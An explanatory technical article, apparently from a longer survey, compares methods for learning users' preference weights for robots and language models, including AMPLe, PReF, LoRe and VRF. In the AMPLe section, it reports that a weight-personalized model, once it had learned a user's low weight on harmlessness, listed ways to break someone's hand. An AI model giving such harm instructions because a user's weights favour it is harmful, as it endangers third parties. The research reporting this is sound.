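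### Asking ChatGPT for the weights

The third method requires only a sentence or two from the user. The researchers gave ChatGPT a prompt describing the search task and defining the five objectives. They asked it for five weights that sum to one, with a much higher weight on the most important objective than on the least important. They tried the prompt with and without six worked examples from human experts, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

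Cosine similarity was 0.530 for the basic prompt and 0.529 with examples. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised it to 0.614, but combining it with examples lowered the similarity to 0.482. Llama-2-70B, an open-weight language model, scored between 0.287 and 0.360.

The examples didn't help, even though two of them closely resemble test scenarios in which a child is asleep or the user is late for work. A mistake in the prompt may be responsible. The original version of *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) lists safety as the fourth objective, but its example about the sleeping child puts the large weight of 0.6 in fifth place, which belongs to object exploration. An answer that copied this mistake would have a cosine similarity of only 0.375 with the intended weights. The 2024 version corrects the example but reports the same scores, so ChatGPT might have done better with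 a correct prompt than these figures suggest. The general approach has stayed in use, and in 2026 Shen and colleagues included a version with a newer language model among their comparison methods.

Instructions can also be too vague to determine the weights. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a robot arm to "stay away" without saying from what. A language model compares the user's demonstration with the shortest path. If the demonstrated path curves around a laptop, the model can rewrite the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". A language model also marks which measurements matter for that instruction, and training penalizes the reward function for responding to the others. This method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data.

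### Agreement with experts and with people

Five people also judged the robot's behaviour. In each question, a participant read a scenario and watched two runs, one using the weights inferred for that scenario and one using weights inferred for a different scenario. The method scored a win if the participant preferred the run made for the scenario they had read. Random guessing would give a win rate of 0.5. Both runs in a question came from the same method, so participants never compared the methods directly.

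| Input | Answers | Runs watched | Cosine similarity to expert weights | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | – | – | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not tested |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| Instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | – | – | 0.614 | 0.600 |

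Groups of two came first on both measures. Hwang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 17.8% in the human test, which is the relative increase from 0.552 to 0.650, or about ten percentage points. The written instruction came second in that test, although its weights matched the experts' less closely than those from the demonstration.

Part of the explanation is that cosine similarity and win rate measure different things. Suppose a method ignored the user and always returned equal weights. In the experts' worked examples, a single priority usually gets 0.6 and the other objectives get 0.1 each. Equal weights have a cosine similarity of 0.707 with such a vector, which is exactly the demonstration method's score. Across all six examples, equal weights would score between 0.66 and 0.77. But they would make the robot behave the same way in every scenario, so the win rate would be 0.5. If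 the experts' weights for the test scenarios resemble those in the examples, the demonstration method's score of 0.707 is no evidence that it learned anything about the user.

For people to prefer its results, a method has to change the robot's behavior in the right direction from one scenario to another. ChatGPT could do this without getting the weights right. If it gave safety a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6 for the sleeping child, the robot might still move more carefully than it would for someone in a hurry. ChatGPT also worked from a scenario description much like the one participants read, while the demonstration method had to infer the user's priorities only from how they steered the robot.

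Chance may also have affected the ranking. Each participant judged 50 pairs per method, for a total of 250 judgments per method. Even if these were all independent, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 0.06. The instruction's 0.600 is clearly better than guessing, but the test can't reliably distinguish it from 0.556 for the demonstration or 0.650 for groups of two.

The expert weights are useful for checking whether a method identifies the main priority in a scenario, but they are weaker evidence about the exact weights. A vector with all its weight on safety has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one that gives safety 0.6 and each other objective 0.1. The pairwise method's score of 0.897 after 500 answers could therefore mean that it identified only the top priority in each scenario.

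The experts' weights also may not produce the behaviour people want. The experts had to state weights directly, which these methods are supposed to spare users from doing. None of the five objectives measures noise, so the experts used safety as the nearest substitute for the sleeping child. The effect of a weight also depends on the trained model. In RoboTHOR, a second set of simulated homes, the average safety score was −3.162 with equal weights. Making safety's weight ten times the others raised the score to −1.485, but doing the same for path efficiency raised it almost as much, to −1.488. The human test included no runs made with the expert weights, so it can't show whether people would have preferred those weights to the inferred ones.

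### Fixed and linear preferences

All three methods assume that a user's preferences stay constant and that a weighted sum can express them. Hwang and colleagues state both assumptions and leave changing and non-linear preferences to future work.

The robot can accept a new weight vector for each search, but the inference treats all of a person's answers as evidence about the same weights. Someone might want the robot to be quick in the kitchen but careful outside a child's bedroom, and answers about the two places would pull the estimate in opposite directions. De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, note that preferences can change and may depend on context, and they built a navigation system that adapts to new preferences without retraining. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot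 Navigation* (2026) derives the weights from both the user's instructions and the robot's surroundings.

The linear assumption rules out thresholds, even for a user whose preferences never change. For example, a parent might not mind noise until it is loud enough to wake the child.

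## AMPLe: choosing comparisons that halve the remaining weights

The pairwise method in Promptable Behaviors picked pairs at random and needed 500 comparisons to get close to the experts' weights. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces AMPLe (Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning), which estimates a user's weights for a language model that already accepts a weight vector. AMPLe instead chooses each pair of answers so that, whichever one the user prefers, about half of the remaining possible weights become much less likely.

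The strategy comes from *generalized binary search*. Ordinary binary search finds a number between 1 and 100 by asking whether it is above 50, then above 25 or 75, and so on. Weight vectors with three or more entries have no such order, so generalized binary search picks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Singling out one of N candidates takes at least log₂ N error-free replies. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) proves that this strategy needs at most a constant multiple of that number under certain geometric conditions. Weight vectors meet these conditions if the system can ask about any combination of score differences.

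### The loop and the update

AMPLe starts from a uniform prior over the simplex of weight vectors. In each round, the user provides a prompt, and the system has a pool of answer pairs for it. For each pair, the system uses the current posterior to predict how likely the user is to pick each answer. It shows the user the pair whose prediction is closest to 50/50, updates the posterior with the user's choice and takes the most probable weight vector as its new estimate. Exact predictions would require averaging over the whole simplex, so the system averages over a random sample of vectors from the posterior instead.

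The update multiplies the probability of each weight vector w by

L(y | w) = (1 − 2γ) × sigmoid(y β w·Δr) + γ,

then rescales the results to sum to one. Here Δr is the first answer's scores minus the second's, and y is +1 if the user picks the first answer and −1 if they pick the second. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry update. A positive γ keeps the factor between γ and 1 − γ.

Oh and colleagues set β to infinity, which turns the sigmoid into a step. Vectors that agree with the reply get the factor 1 − γ, and the rest get γ. With a finite β, the factor keeps rising with distance from the dividing line, so after a single reply the most probable vector is always a corner of the simplex, as if the user cared about only one quality. The step avoids this by giving the same factor to all vectors on the same side of the line. However, with β at infinity and γ = 0, one mistaken reply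 would permanently exclude the true weights, as in the method of Zionts and Wallenius. With a positive γ, later replies can raise their probability again.

### A mistake and a recovery

Suppose Erik cares equally about helpfulness and humour, so his weight on helpfulness is 0.5. The first pair has Δr = (0.6, −0.4), so the first answer is more helpful and the second is funnier. For a weight w on helpfulness, the weighted sums differ by 0.6w − 0.4(1 − w) = w − 0.4, so the dividing weight is 0.4. Under the uniform prior, Erik's weight has a 0.60 probability of being above 0.4. He picks the more helpful answer. With γ = 0.1, this raises the probability to (0.60 × 0.9) / (0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1), or about 0.93.

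Half of the probability now lies above 0.68, so the best second question has a dividing weight of 0.68. Erik should pick the funnier answer, but he reads carelessly and picks the other one. The table shows the rest of the search, assuming he makes no more mistakes and the pool always contains a pair that splits the probability evenly.

| Question | Dividing weight | Weight implied by the reply | Probability that the weight is below 0.68 | Most probable weights |
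|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | above | 50% | 0.40 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | above (mistake) | 10% | 0.68 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.82 | below | 18% | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.74 | below | 32% | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.70 | below | 58% | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.63 | below | 92% | 0.40 to 0.63, tied with 0.68 to 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.51 | below | 98% | 0.40 to 0.51 |

Erik needs about five extra questions because of the mistake. The estimate recovers later than the probabilities do because, when β is infinite, the most probable vectors are those that contradict the fewest replies. After question 5, weights between 0.68 and 0.70 contradict none of the replies, while Erik's true weight contradicts one.

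For a given set of replies, γ therefore also has no effect on which vectors rank highest. It affects only the choice of later questions. This helps explain why Oh and colleagues' estimates hardly changed when they varied γ from 0.1 to 0.3.

### When the ordinary update goes wrong

Oh and colleagues prove that the ordinary update may never find the true weights, even if the user answers an unlimited number of random questions. In their counterexample, the user has weights (0.1, 0.9) and never makes a mistake, while the update assumes β = 1. In all but one pair in the pool, the answers differ only on the first quality, with Δr = (−1, 0). The remaining pair has Δr = (−4, 1).

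The user's reply to the unusual pair shows that the first weight is below 0.2, but every reply to a common pair raises the estimate. At β = 1, someone with a first weight of 0.1 would pick the better answer in a common pair only 52% of the time, compared with 73% for someone with a first weight of 1. This user picks it every time, so the update favors a large weight, as probably happened in Promptable Behaviors. If the pool contains 20 or more pairs, the estimate approaches (1, 0), almost the opposite of the true weights.

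The proof therefore depends on the assumed noise level differing from the actual one. If users follow the Bradley–Terry model and the update uses the right β, the estimate converges, given enough varied questions. Estimating β together with the weights would also remove the bias, and Bayesian Pairwise Merging, a method for mixing specialist models, infers both. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the noise level is impossible to identify without feedback on a known reward function, but this isn't a problem when the weights must sum to one.

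In the constructed case, β would grow without limit in a joint fit, and any first weight below 0.2 would then be consistent with every reply. AMPLe's update leaves the same range, and no question in this pool could narrow it further. Oh and colleagues give AMPLe's expected error here as zero, but a random pick between 0 and 0.2 differs from 0.1 by 0.05 on average.

Assuming too much reliability instead makes the system too confident in mistaken answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who gave feedback on routes through a grid. They first estimated β from 20 calibration answers, in which the simulated person pursued a known goal, and then inferred an unknown goal from five more answers. When the feedback was very noisy, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and nearly as well as knowing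 the true β. Because of this overconfidence, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, so they recommend a low value when in doubt.

Ghosal and colleagues support this advice with a proposition that if a person makes no errors, the true reward is among the best fits whatever β the system assumes. The case with weights (0.1, 0.9) contradicts it, because (1, 0) fits those replies better. Their proof uses only the fact that the chosen option has the highest reward, but the fit also depends on how far its reward exceeds the others. The advice is still reasonable for short sessions, because a low β keeps the posterior wide after five answers, while the bias that Oh and colleagues describe persists after thousands.

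### How the number of questions grows

Oh and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the estimate from AMPLe's own update is more than a distance ε from the true weights. They say that the bound falls to zero, but their formal theorem states only that it decreases with every reply, and gives no rate.

The theorem has two further limits. First, the dividing lines of the available pairs cut the simplex into cells, and no question in the pool can distinguish two vectors in the same cell, so ε can't be smaller than the largest cell. Second, γ must be higher than the user's error rate on every pair in the pool. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors approach 50% as two answers become equally good. At β = 5, a user picks the worse answer 38% of the time when the two answers' weighted sums differ by 0.1, so a γ of 0.3 would be too low.

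The proof comes from Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*, a companion to the geometry paper. It uses the same two-valued update and explains why picking the most even split can become slow. Once a single candidate has most of the probability, the reply to nearly every question is predictable and reveals little. Nowak changes the selection rule to guarantee exponentially fast convergence. If the system confidently predicts opposite replies to two neighbouring questions, it asks one at random. AMPLe doesn't include this change, although Oh and colleagues suspect that AMPLe converges exponentially anyway.

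With the modified rule, the number of questions needed to find the right candidate with probability 1 − δ is at most

(1/λ) × log(N/δ), where λ = ¼ × (1 − γ(1 − α)/(1 − γ) − α(1 − γ)/γ).

Here α is the user's highest error rate on any question. Covering the simplex for d dimensions takes roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) candidates spaced about ε apart, so log N is roughly proportional to (d − 1) × log(1/ε). Each extra decimal place of precision adds about the same number of questions, and so does each extra dimension. For error-free replies and ε = 0.01, perfect halving takes about 7 questions with two dimensions and 20 with four. Mistakes make λ smaller. Compared with error-free replies, the guaranteed number of questions with the best choice of γ is 2.5 times as high at an error rate of 10%, 5 times as high at 20% and about 50 times as high at 40%.

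In *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016) reach the same kind of growth by splitting a d-dimensional search into d − 1 two-dimensional searches. They also show that repeating each question and taking the majority reply is less efficient. Repetition would probably help even less with real people, because someone who misjudges a pair once may misjudge it again for the same reason.

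These results assume that the error rate stays below a fixed limit under 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the search gets harder as it progresses, because questions that split a narrow range of weights are close to ties. If β = 5 and the score differences are as large as in Erik's first question, one reply provides at most β²/4 = 6.25 units of Fisher information, which measures how much an observation narrows an estimate, in this case of the weight. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 therefore takes at least 64 replies, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 1,600. Good selection avoids wasted questions, but it can't restore logarithmic growth in the number of replies needed.

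Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, derive how the number of replies needed to reach error ε grows for random questions with this kind of noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as d/(β²ε²) for users with β below about 1, and as d/(βε²) for more reliable users. Once β exceeds about 1/ε, mistakes hardly matter and the number grows as d/ε. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many replies for all but the most reliable users.

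### Questions that people can answer

A question that splits the posterior evenly can still be a bad question. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. The most even split compares 4.9 with 5.1, which a person can barely tell apart. They also prove that volume removal, the selection rule of Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options, because a person is equally likely to choose either one.

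Their alternative, information gain, scores a question by how much knowing the person's weights would reduce the system's uncertainty about the reply. Identical options score zero, since the person would have to guess. In simulations, the system learned faster with this rule than with volume removal, and people who used it with a real robot found its questions easier.

AMPLe avoids only part of this problem. It removes pairs with identical scores from the pool, but its step-shaped update does not depend on the size of the score differences. A pair with Δr = (0.006, −0.004) has the same dividing weight as Erik's first pair, so AMPLe rates the two questions as equally good. At β = 5, Erik would answer the first pair correctly 62% of the time and this one 50.1% of the time. If users made mistakes at a constant rate, the uncertainty that information gain subtracts would be the same for every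 pair, and AMPLe and information gain would choose the same questions. They differ when mistakes are more common near ties.

Near-ties still have a use. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want to predict which answer people prefer in every pair of a dataset. They argue against asking about the pairs with the most uncertain utility difference, since the sign of a large difference can be clear even when its size isn't. Their method concentrates on pairs whose sign is still in doubt, and they prove the first bound on the number of replies that depends on how close the pairs in a particular dataset are. For estimating weights, the best near-ties combine large advantages on some dimensions with large disadvantages on others, so that a small change in the weights tips the balance. (PReF, which learns its dimensions from other users, selects questions with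 a confidence set instead.)

A better prior can also reduce the number of questions needed. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build a prior from a person's earlier demonstrations to a robot arm. The prior is narrow for the weights of features the person taught well, flat for those the person neglected and concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. Questions chosen by information gain then focus on the neglected features. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the new prior improved the results, and so did telling people which features to focus on. AMPLe starts from a uniform prior, so it does not use what the user has already said or done.

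### Tests with simulated users

Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on three tasks. In the first, an assistant's answers had scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. In the second, summaries had three scores, including one for faithfulness. In the third, GPT-4 scored news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For the first two tasks, a weight-conditioned model wrote 320 answers to a prompt using random weights, and the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of these answers.

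The simulated users followed the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 5, about 10% of their replies were wrong in the assistant task and about 20% in the three-score summary task. The table shows how often the weights estimated with each of four combinations of question selection and update predicted the wrong preference for these noisy users.

| Questions | Update | Assistant, 10 replies | Assistant, 20 | Assistant, 100 | Summaries, 10 replies | Summaries, 20 | Summaries, 100 |
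|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 14.1% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Selected | Ordinary | 5.8% | 5.3% | 2.4% | 24.3% | 25.7% | 6.4% |
| Random | AMPLe's | 11.0% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 21.8% | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| Selected | AMPLe's | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

With random questions and the ordinary update, the error hardly fell between 10 and 100 replies, which is consistent with a lasting bias. But after 10 random questions, AMPLe's update did worse than the ordinary one, probably because it ignores the strength of each preference and so learns less from a few noisy replies. In the summary task, using the ordinary update's biased posterior to select questions also backfired at first.

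The win rates after 10 replies show the same interaction between question selection and the update. Against random questions with the ordinary update, selecting questions alone won only 47.6% of comparisons, changing the update alone won 59.0%, and AMPLe, which does both, won 82.4%. AMPLe also won 75.7% against random questions with its own update and 83.9% against selected questions with the ordinary update.

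With four dimensions, AMPLe converged within about 20 rounds for users who made no errors and 40 rounds for users who gave wrong replies about 10% of the time. That is far fewer rounds than in Promptable Behaviors, but the tasks and the noise differ. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) also notes that Bayesian question selection often needs many replies in practice.

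Parts of the set-up also made precise estimates easier. The main tests used the same prompt in every round, and the researchers chose true weights in regions where many dividing lines meet. Errors were larger when the prompt changed each round, although AMPLe still did best. It also did best in a test with users whose true weights came from all parts of the triangle.

More accurate weights didn't always produce a better answer by ordinary standards. One simulated user had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and asked how to break someone's hand. After 5 replies, when the estimate was still far off, the model discouraged violence and suggested getting help. After 10 replies, the estimate was much closer, and the model listed ways to do it.

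The simulated users valued answers by a weighted sum of the same scores that AMPLe used to estimate their weights, so the tests can't show that real people have such weights, or that the reward models measure helpfulness and humour as people see them. The simulated users' tastes also stayed the same between replies, and their mistakes were independent. No method in the comparison estimated β, so an ordinary update with a fitted noise level might close some of the gap.

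## PReF: fitting a new user's weights on dimensions learned from other users

AMPLe can only find weights for qualities that a developer has already built a reward model for. If someone's choices depend on how confident an answer sounds, and no reward model scores confidence, asking more questions won't reveal that preference. PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) learns the dimensions from the choices of earlier users. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) assume that people's tastes differ along only a few dimensions, so 10 to 20 answers should be enough to find a new user's weights.

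### Learning dimensions from a table of choices

PReF starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each comparison. In this invented example, a plus means the user picked the first answer and a minus means they picked the second.

| User | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | + | + | + | + |
| Goran | + | + | − | − |
| Hana | − | ? | + | + |
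| Ivo | − | − | − | − |

Hana skipped comparison 2, but everyone else answered it the same way as comparison 1, so she would probably have picked the second answer. If a plus counts as 1 and a minus as −1, two patterns, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), reproduce the whole table. Farah's row is the sum of the two, so her weights are (1, 1). Goran's are (1, −1), Hana's (−1, 1) and Ivo's (−1, −1). The patterns come from the choices alone, but someone who read the answers might notice that the first two comparisons pair a long answer with a short one, and the last two pair a formal answer with a casual one.

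Real choices are less regular, so PReF works with probabilities:

P(user i picks the first answer in pair m) = sigmoid(λᵢ · Δφₘ).

Here λᵢ is the user's weight vector, and φ lists the scores from the *base reward functions*, which are the learned dimensions. Δφₘ is the first answer's scores minus the second's. This is the Bradley–Terry model without a separate β. The weights don't have to sum to one, so a weight vector with a larger magnitude describes a person who chooses more consistently.

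Training has to find the weights and the scores together, and because the two are multiplied, it can get stuck in many different poor solutions. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a table as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one explains. If A is the table of users' choices, with 1 where a user preferred the first answer and 0 where they preferred the second, the decomposition is A = UΣVᵀ. PReF keeps the J largest values in Σ and uses UΣ^(1/2) as the starting weights and Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ as the starting score differences. A small language model then learns to produce these scores from the text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

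The SVD treats each choice as if it were a probability, so a second step adjusts the language model and the weights to make the observed choices as likely as possible. This step also penalizes the squared size of the weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed either the SVD start or the penalty, accuracy varied more between training runs.

### Why a learned weight has no meaning by itself

The patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) reproduce the example table just as well. With these patterns, Farah's weights are (1, 0), Goran's (0, 1), Hana's (0, −1) and Ivo's (−1, 0). Farah cares equally about two dimensions in the first description and about only one in the second, but both descriptions predict the same choices.

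The same is true of any set of learned dimensions. For every invertible matrix R,

λᵀΔφ = (λᵀR⁻¹)(RΔφ),

so the system can transform the scores with R, reverse the transformation in the weights and leave every prediction unchanged. In the example, R replaces the two dimensions with their sum and difference. The penalty discourages very large weights, but it can't settle the matter, because rotating the dimensions leaves the length of every weight vector the same.

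A learned weight can also be negative, which is useful for a quality such as length that some people want more of and others less. But a negative weight could mean that the user likes short answers, or long ones if the dimension happens to run from long to short. Developers would therefore need to work out what each dimension measures before an app could show users these weights as settings. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers at both ends of the main directions of variation and asked it to describe the difference. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the attributes they had used to create the data.

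Which answers lie on the preference front also depends on the choice of dimensions. Suppose one answer scores (2, 3) on the learned dimensions and another scores (1, 1), so the first is better on both. After the change to sums and differences, the scores are (5, −1) and (2, 0), and neither answer is better on both. A given user's weighted sum still ranks the answers in the same order, and PReF needs only that order to choose an answer.

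### Choosing questions for a new user

For a new user, PReF keeps the base reward functions fixed and fits only the weights. It looks for the λ that maximizes

L(λ) = Σ log sigmoid(yₛ λ·Δφₛ) − (c/2) ‖λ‖²,

where yₛ is +1 or −1 for the reply to question s, as in AMPLe's update, and c sets the strength of the penalty. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution.

The next question should concern whatever the replies so far have left most uncertain. PReF measures this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the estimate. With its sign reversed, it is

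H = Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ) ΔφₛΔφₛᵀ + cI,

where pₛ is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer and I is the identity matrix. The plausible weight vectors form an ellipsoid around the estimate, stretched in the directions where H is small. For a new pair, the largest possible error in the predicted difference is proportional to √(ΔφᵀH⁻¹Δφ), and PReF asks about the pair with the highest value. Among pairs with equally large score differences, the best one points along the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue.

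Suppose the two learned dimensions are length and formality, and c is 0.1. Julia's first pair has Δφ = (0.8, 0.6), so the first answer is longer and more formal, and she picks it. The best-fitting weights are (1.31, 0.98), which give her an 84% chance of making that choice, and H has the rows (0.187, 0.066) and (0.066, 0.149). Its eigenvalues are 0.237 in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which the first pair tested, and 0.1 in the untested direction (0.6, −0.8). A second pair with the same Δφ would have an uncertainty of √(1/0.237), or about 2.1, while a pair with Δφ = (0.6, −0.8) would have √(1/0.1), or about 3.2.

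PReF therefore offers Julia a longer, more casual answer and a shorter, more formal one. She picks the longer one, and the estimate moves to (2.29, −0.33). Under the new estimate, length explains her first choice, and formality counts slightly against an answer.

The system gave each of Julia's two possible second replies a 50% chance, so AMPLe's halving rule could have chosen the same pair. AMPLe's rule ignores the size of the score differences, while PReF's uncertainty doubles when the differences double, which favours answers that a person can easily tell apart. However, PReF's rule doesn't account for how predictable the next reply is, so it can choose a pair for which the current estimate already predicts the reply with confidence.

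Shenfeld and colleagues can guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the true weights only with a radius that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is weak. But the radius is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which question comes next. In their simulations, 15 questions chosen using the ellipsoid gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

More dimensions can describe tastes in finer detail, but the system has to estimate them all from the same few replies. With 40 replies per user, accuracy improved little beyond six base reward functions. The singular values of the table levelled off at about the same number, so a developer could use them to choose the number of dimensions before training.

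The penalty also pulls the weights towards zero, so PReF initially treats a new user as having no preferences. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) instead learn a shared starting weight vector from earlier users, trained so that a single small adjustment, based on a few choices, makes it fit a new user well.

### Tests with simulated users

The first test used seven attributes, such as length, humour and politeness, each with two opposite directions. Each simulated user preferred one direction on each of two attributes, which gives 84 possible users. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote contrasting answers and then played each user, prompted with that user's two preferences.

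Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with two other methods on these users. In variational preference learning (VPL), a network compresses a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input along with each answer. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each user an ideal point in a space of answers and scores an answer by its distance from that point. Each ideal point is a weighted mix of a few prototypes, so a new user needs only a short weight vector, as in PReF.

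| Method | 5 replies | 10 replies | 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The original paper describes these numbers as win rates over unpersonalized answers in the caption, but as AUC in the text. AUC measures how well the learned reward separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Either way, PReF and VPL are level after five replies, and only PReF keeps improving after ten. PAL's low scores may be partly due to the task. When Chen, Chen and colleagues tested PAL on users who simply preferred longer or shorter summaries, it predicted 92% of new users' choices after ten replies each.

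A second test used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers and described themselves in a survey. PReF needs many users to judge the same pair of answers, but PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts. GPT-4o therefore simulated the participants from their survey profiles and made about 110,000 choices, which still filled only about 3% of the table.

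PRISM's participants had also written instructions for their ideal assistant. Shenfeld and colleagues used these as system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a conversation. Answers written under these prompts had a win rate of 61.9% against unpersonalized answers. PReF reached 76.7% after five simulated replies and 80.2% after ten.

This comparison gives PReF an advantage. The profile that GPT-4o read contained the participant's instructions, age, religion, values and ratings of how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy. The simulated replies could reflect all of this, while the system prompt contained only the instructions. A language model also judged the final answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the real participants would have liked PReF's answers better than those written to their own instructions.

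### Tests with people

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT who worked mainly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used the volunteer's choices to fit their weights on base reward functions it had learned from the simulated users with seven attributes. Each of the other 15 comparisons paired a standard GPT-4o answer with a personalized one. Volunteers didn't know that the test had two parts.

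The personalized answers had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. If all the judgments had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide. The extra width probably reflects differences between people. Of the 25 participants in the chart of individual results, some nearly always preferred the personalized answer and others were close to indifferent.

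This is stronger evidence than the simulations gave that dimensions learned from artificial users can be useful for real people, but it doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed. To personalize an answer, GPT-4o revised the standard answer in many randomly chosen styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest score for that volunteer. A revised answer in a livelier style might please most people, whatever their weights. The human test in Promptable Behaviors avoided this problem by comparing each run with one made for a different scenario. A similar test of PReF would compare each volunteer's revision with one chosen for somebody else.

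### LoRe: base functions with weights that sum to one

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also combines shared base reward functions with personal weights, but simplifies the training. It keeps a pretrained reward model fixed and learns only a linear transformation of the model's internal representation of each answer. LoRe does not use SVD for initialization. It also has no rule for choosing questions, so it fits a new user's weights to whatever choices are available.

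LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so a single base function for length can't fit both Farah, who likes long answers, and Hana, who likes short ones. LoRe needs one function that rewards length and another that rewards brevity. Someone who doesn't care about length can have half their weight on each.

The restriction makes the weights easier to read but doesn't make them unique. Suppose there are two base functions and every user's weight on the first is between 0.3 and 0.7. The system could replace the functions with a 70/30 mixture and a 30/70 mixture, and rescale the users' weights to run from 0 to 1, without changing any prediction.

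Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each simulated user's taste is a random mixture of ten reward models. When those tastes were most diverse, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices from nine examples per user, compared with 86.4% for a single reward model shared by everyone. The simulated users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly, because their utility is a weighted sum with non-negative weights.

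They also tested LoRe on real choices from 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half of these people served as new users, with 50 examples each. With 100 training choices from each of the other people, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new users' choices and the shared model predicted 60.0%. With 150, LoRe reached 66.7% and the shared model 64.3%, so most of LoRe's advantage disappeared as the shared model improved. On the original choices in PRISM, with about four examples per new user, LoRe reached 71.0% and the shared model 61.0%.

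### Variational Reward Factorization: a distribution for each user

PReF and LoRe both represent a user with a single weight vector, no matter how many choices it is estimated from. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) instead represents each user with a normal distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that reads each of the user's past choices and outputs a location in a space of tastes, with a variance for how uncertain that location is.

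VRF then combines the choices, giving more influence to those with a low variance. Suppose, in one dimension, that one choice gives a location of 0.2 with a variance of 0.04, and another gives 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. The first counts four times as much, so the combined location is 0.32. The combined variance is 1/(1/0.04 + 1/0.16) = 0.032. This variance falls with every additional choice, even when the locations are far apart, as they are here.

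Each base reward function has its own normal distribution in the same space. The user's weight on a function is proportional to exp(−d²/τ), where τ is a constant and d² is the sum of the squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations of the user's and the function's distributions, divided by the number of dimensions. VRF calculates the weights directly, without running an optimization for each user. Once a language model has processed the choices, this takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PReF, LoRe and PAL.

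The result is still a single weight vector. Greater uncertainty about a user doesn't automatically make their weights more even. If all the base functions had the same standard deviations, the user's standard deviations would add the same amount to every distance and cancel out.

VRF also discounts uncertain predictions during training, using

P(first answer) = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

Here m is the weighted average of the base functions' score differences, and v is the weighted variance of those differences. Suppose a user has equal weights on two functions, and one scores the first answer 3 points higher while the other scores the second answer 1 point higher. Then m is 1 and v is 4, and the predicted probability is 65%, compared with 73% without the discount. Such pairs generally contribute less to training. But v measures disagreement between the base functions, not a lack of evidence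 about the user, so someone who reliably values two qualities equally gets the same discount after a hundred choices as after three.

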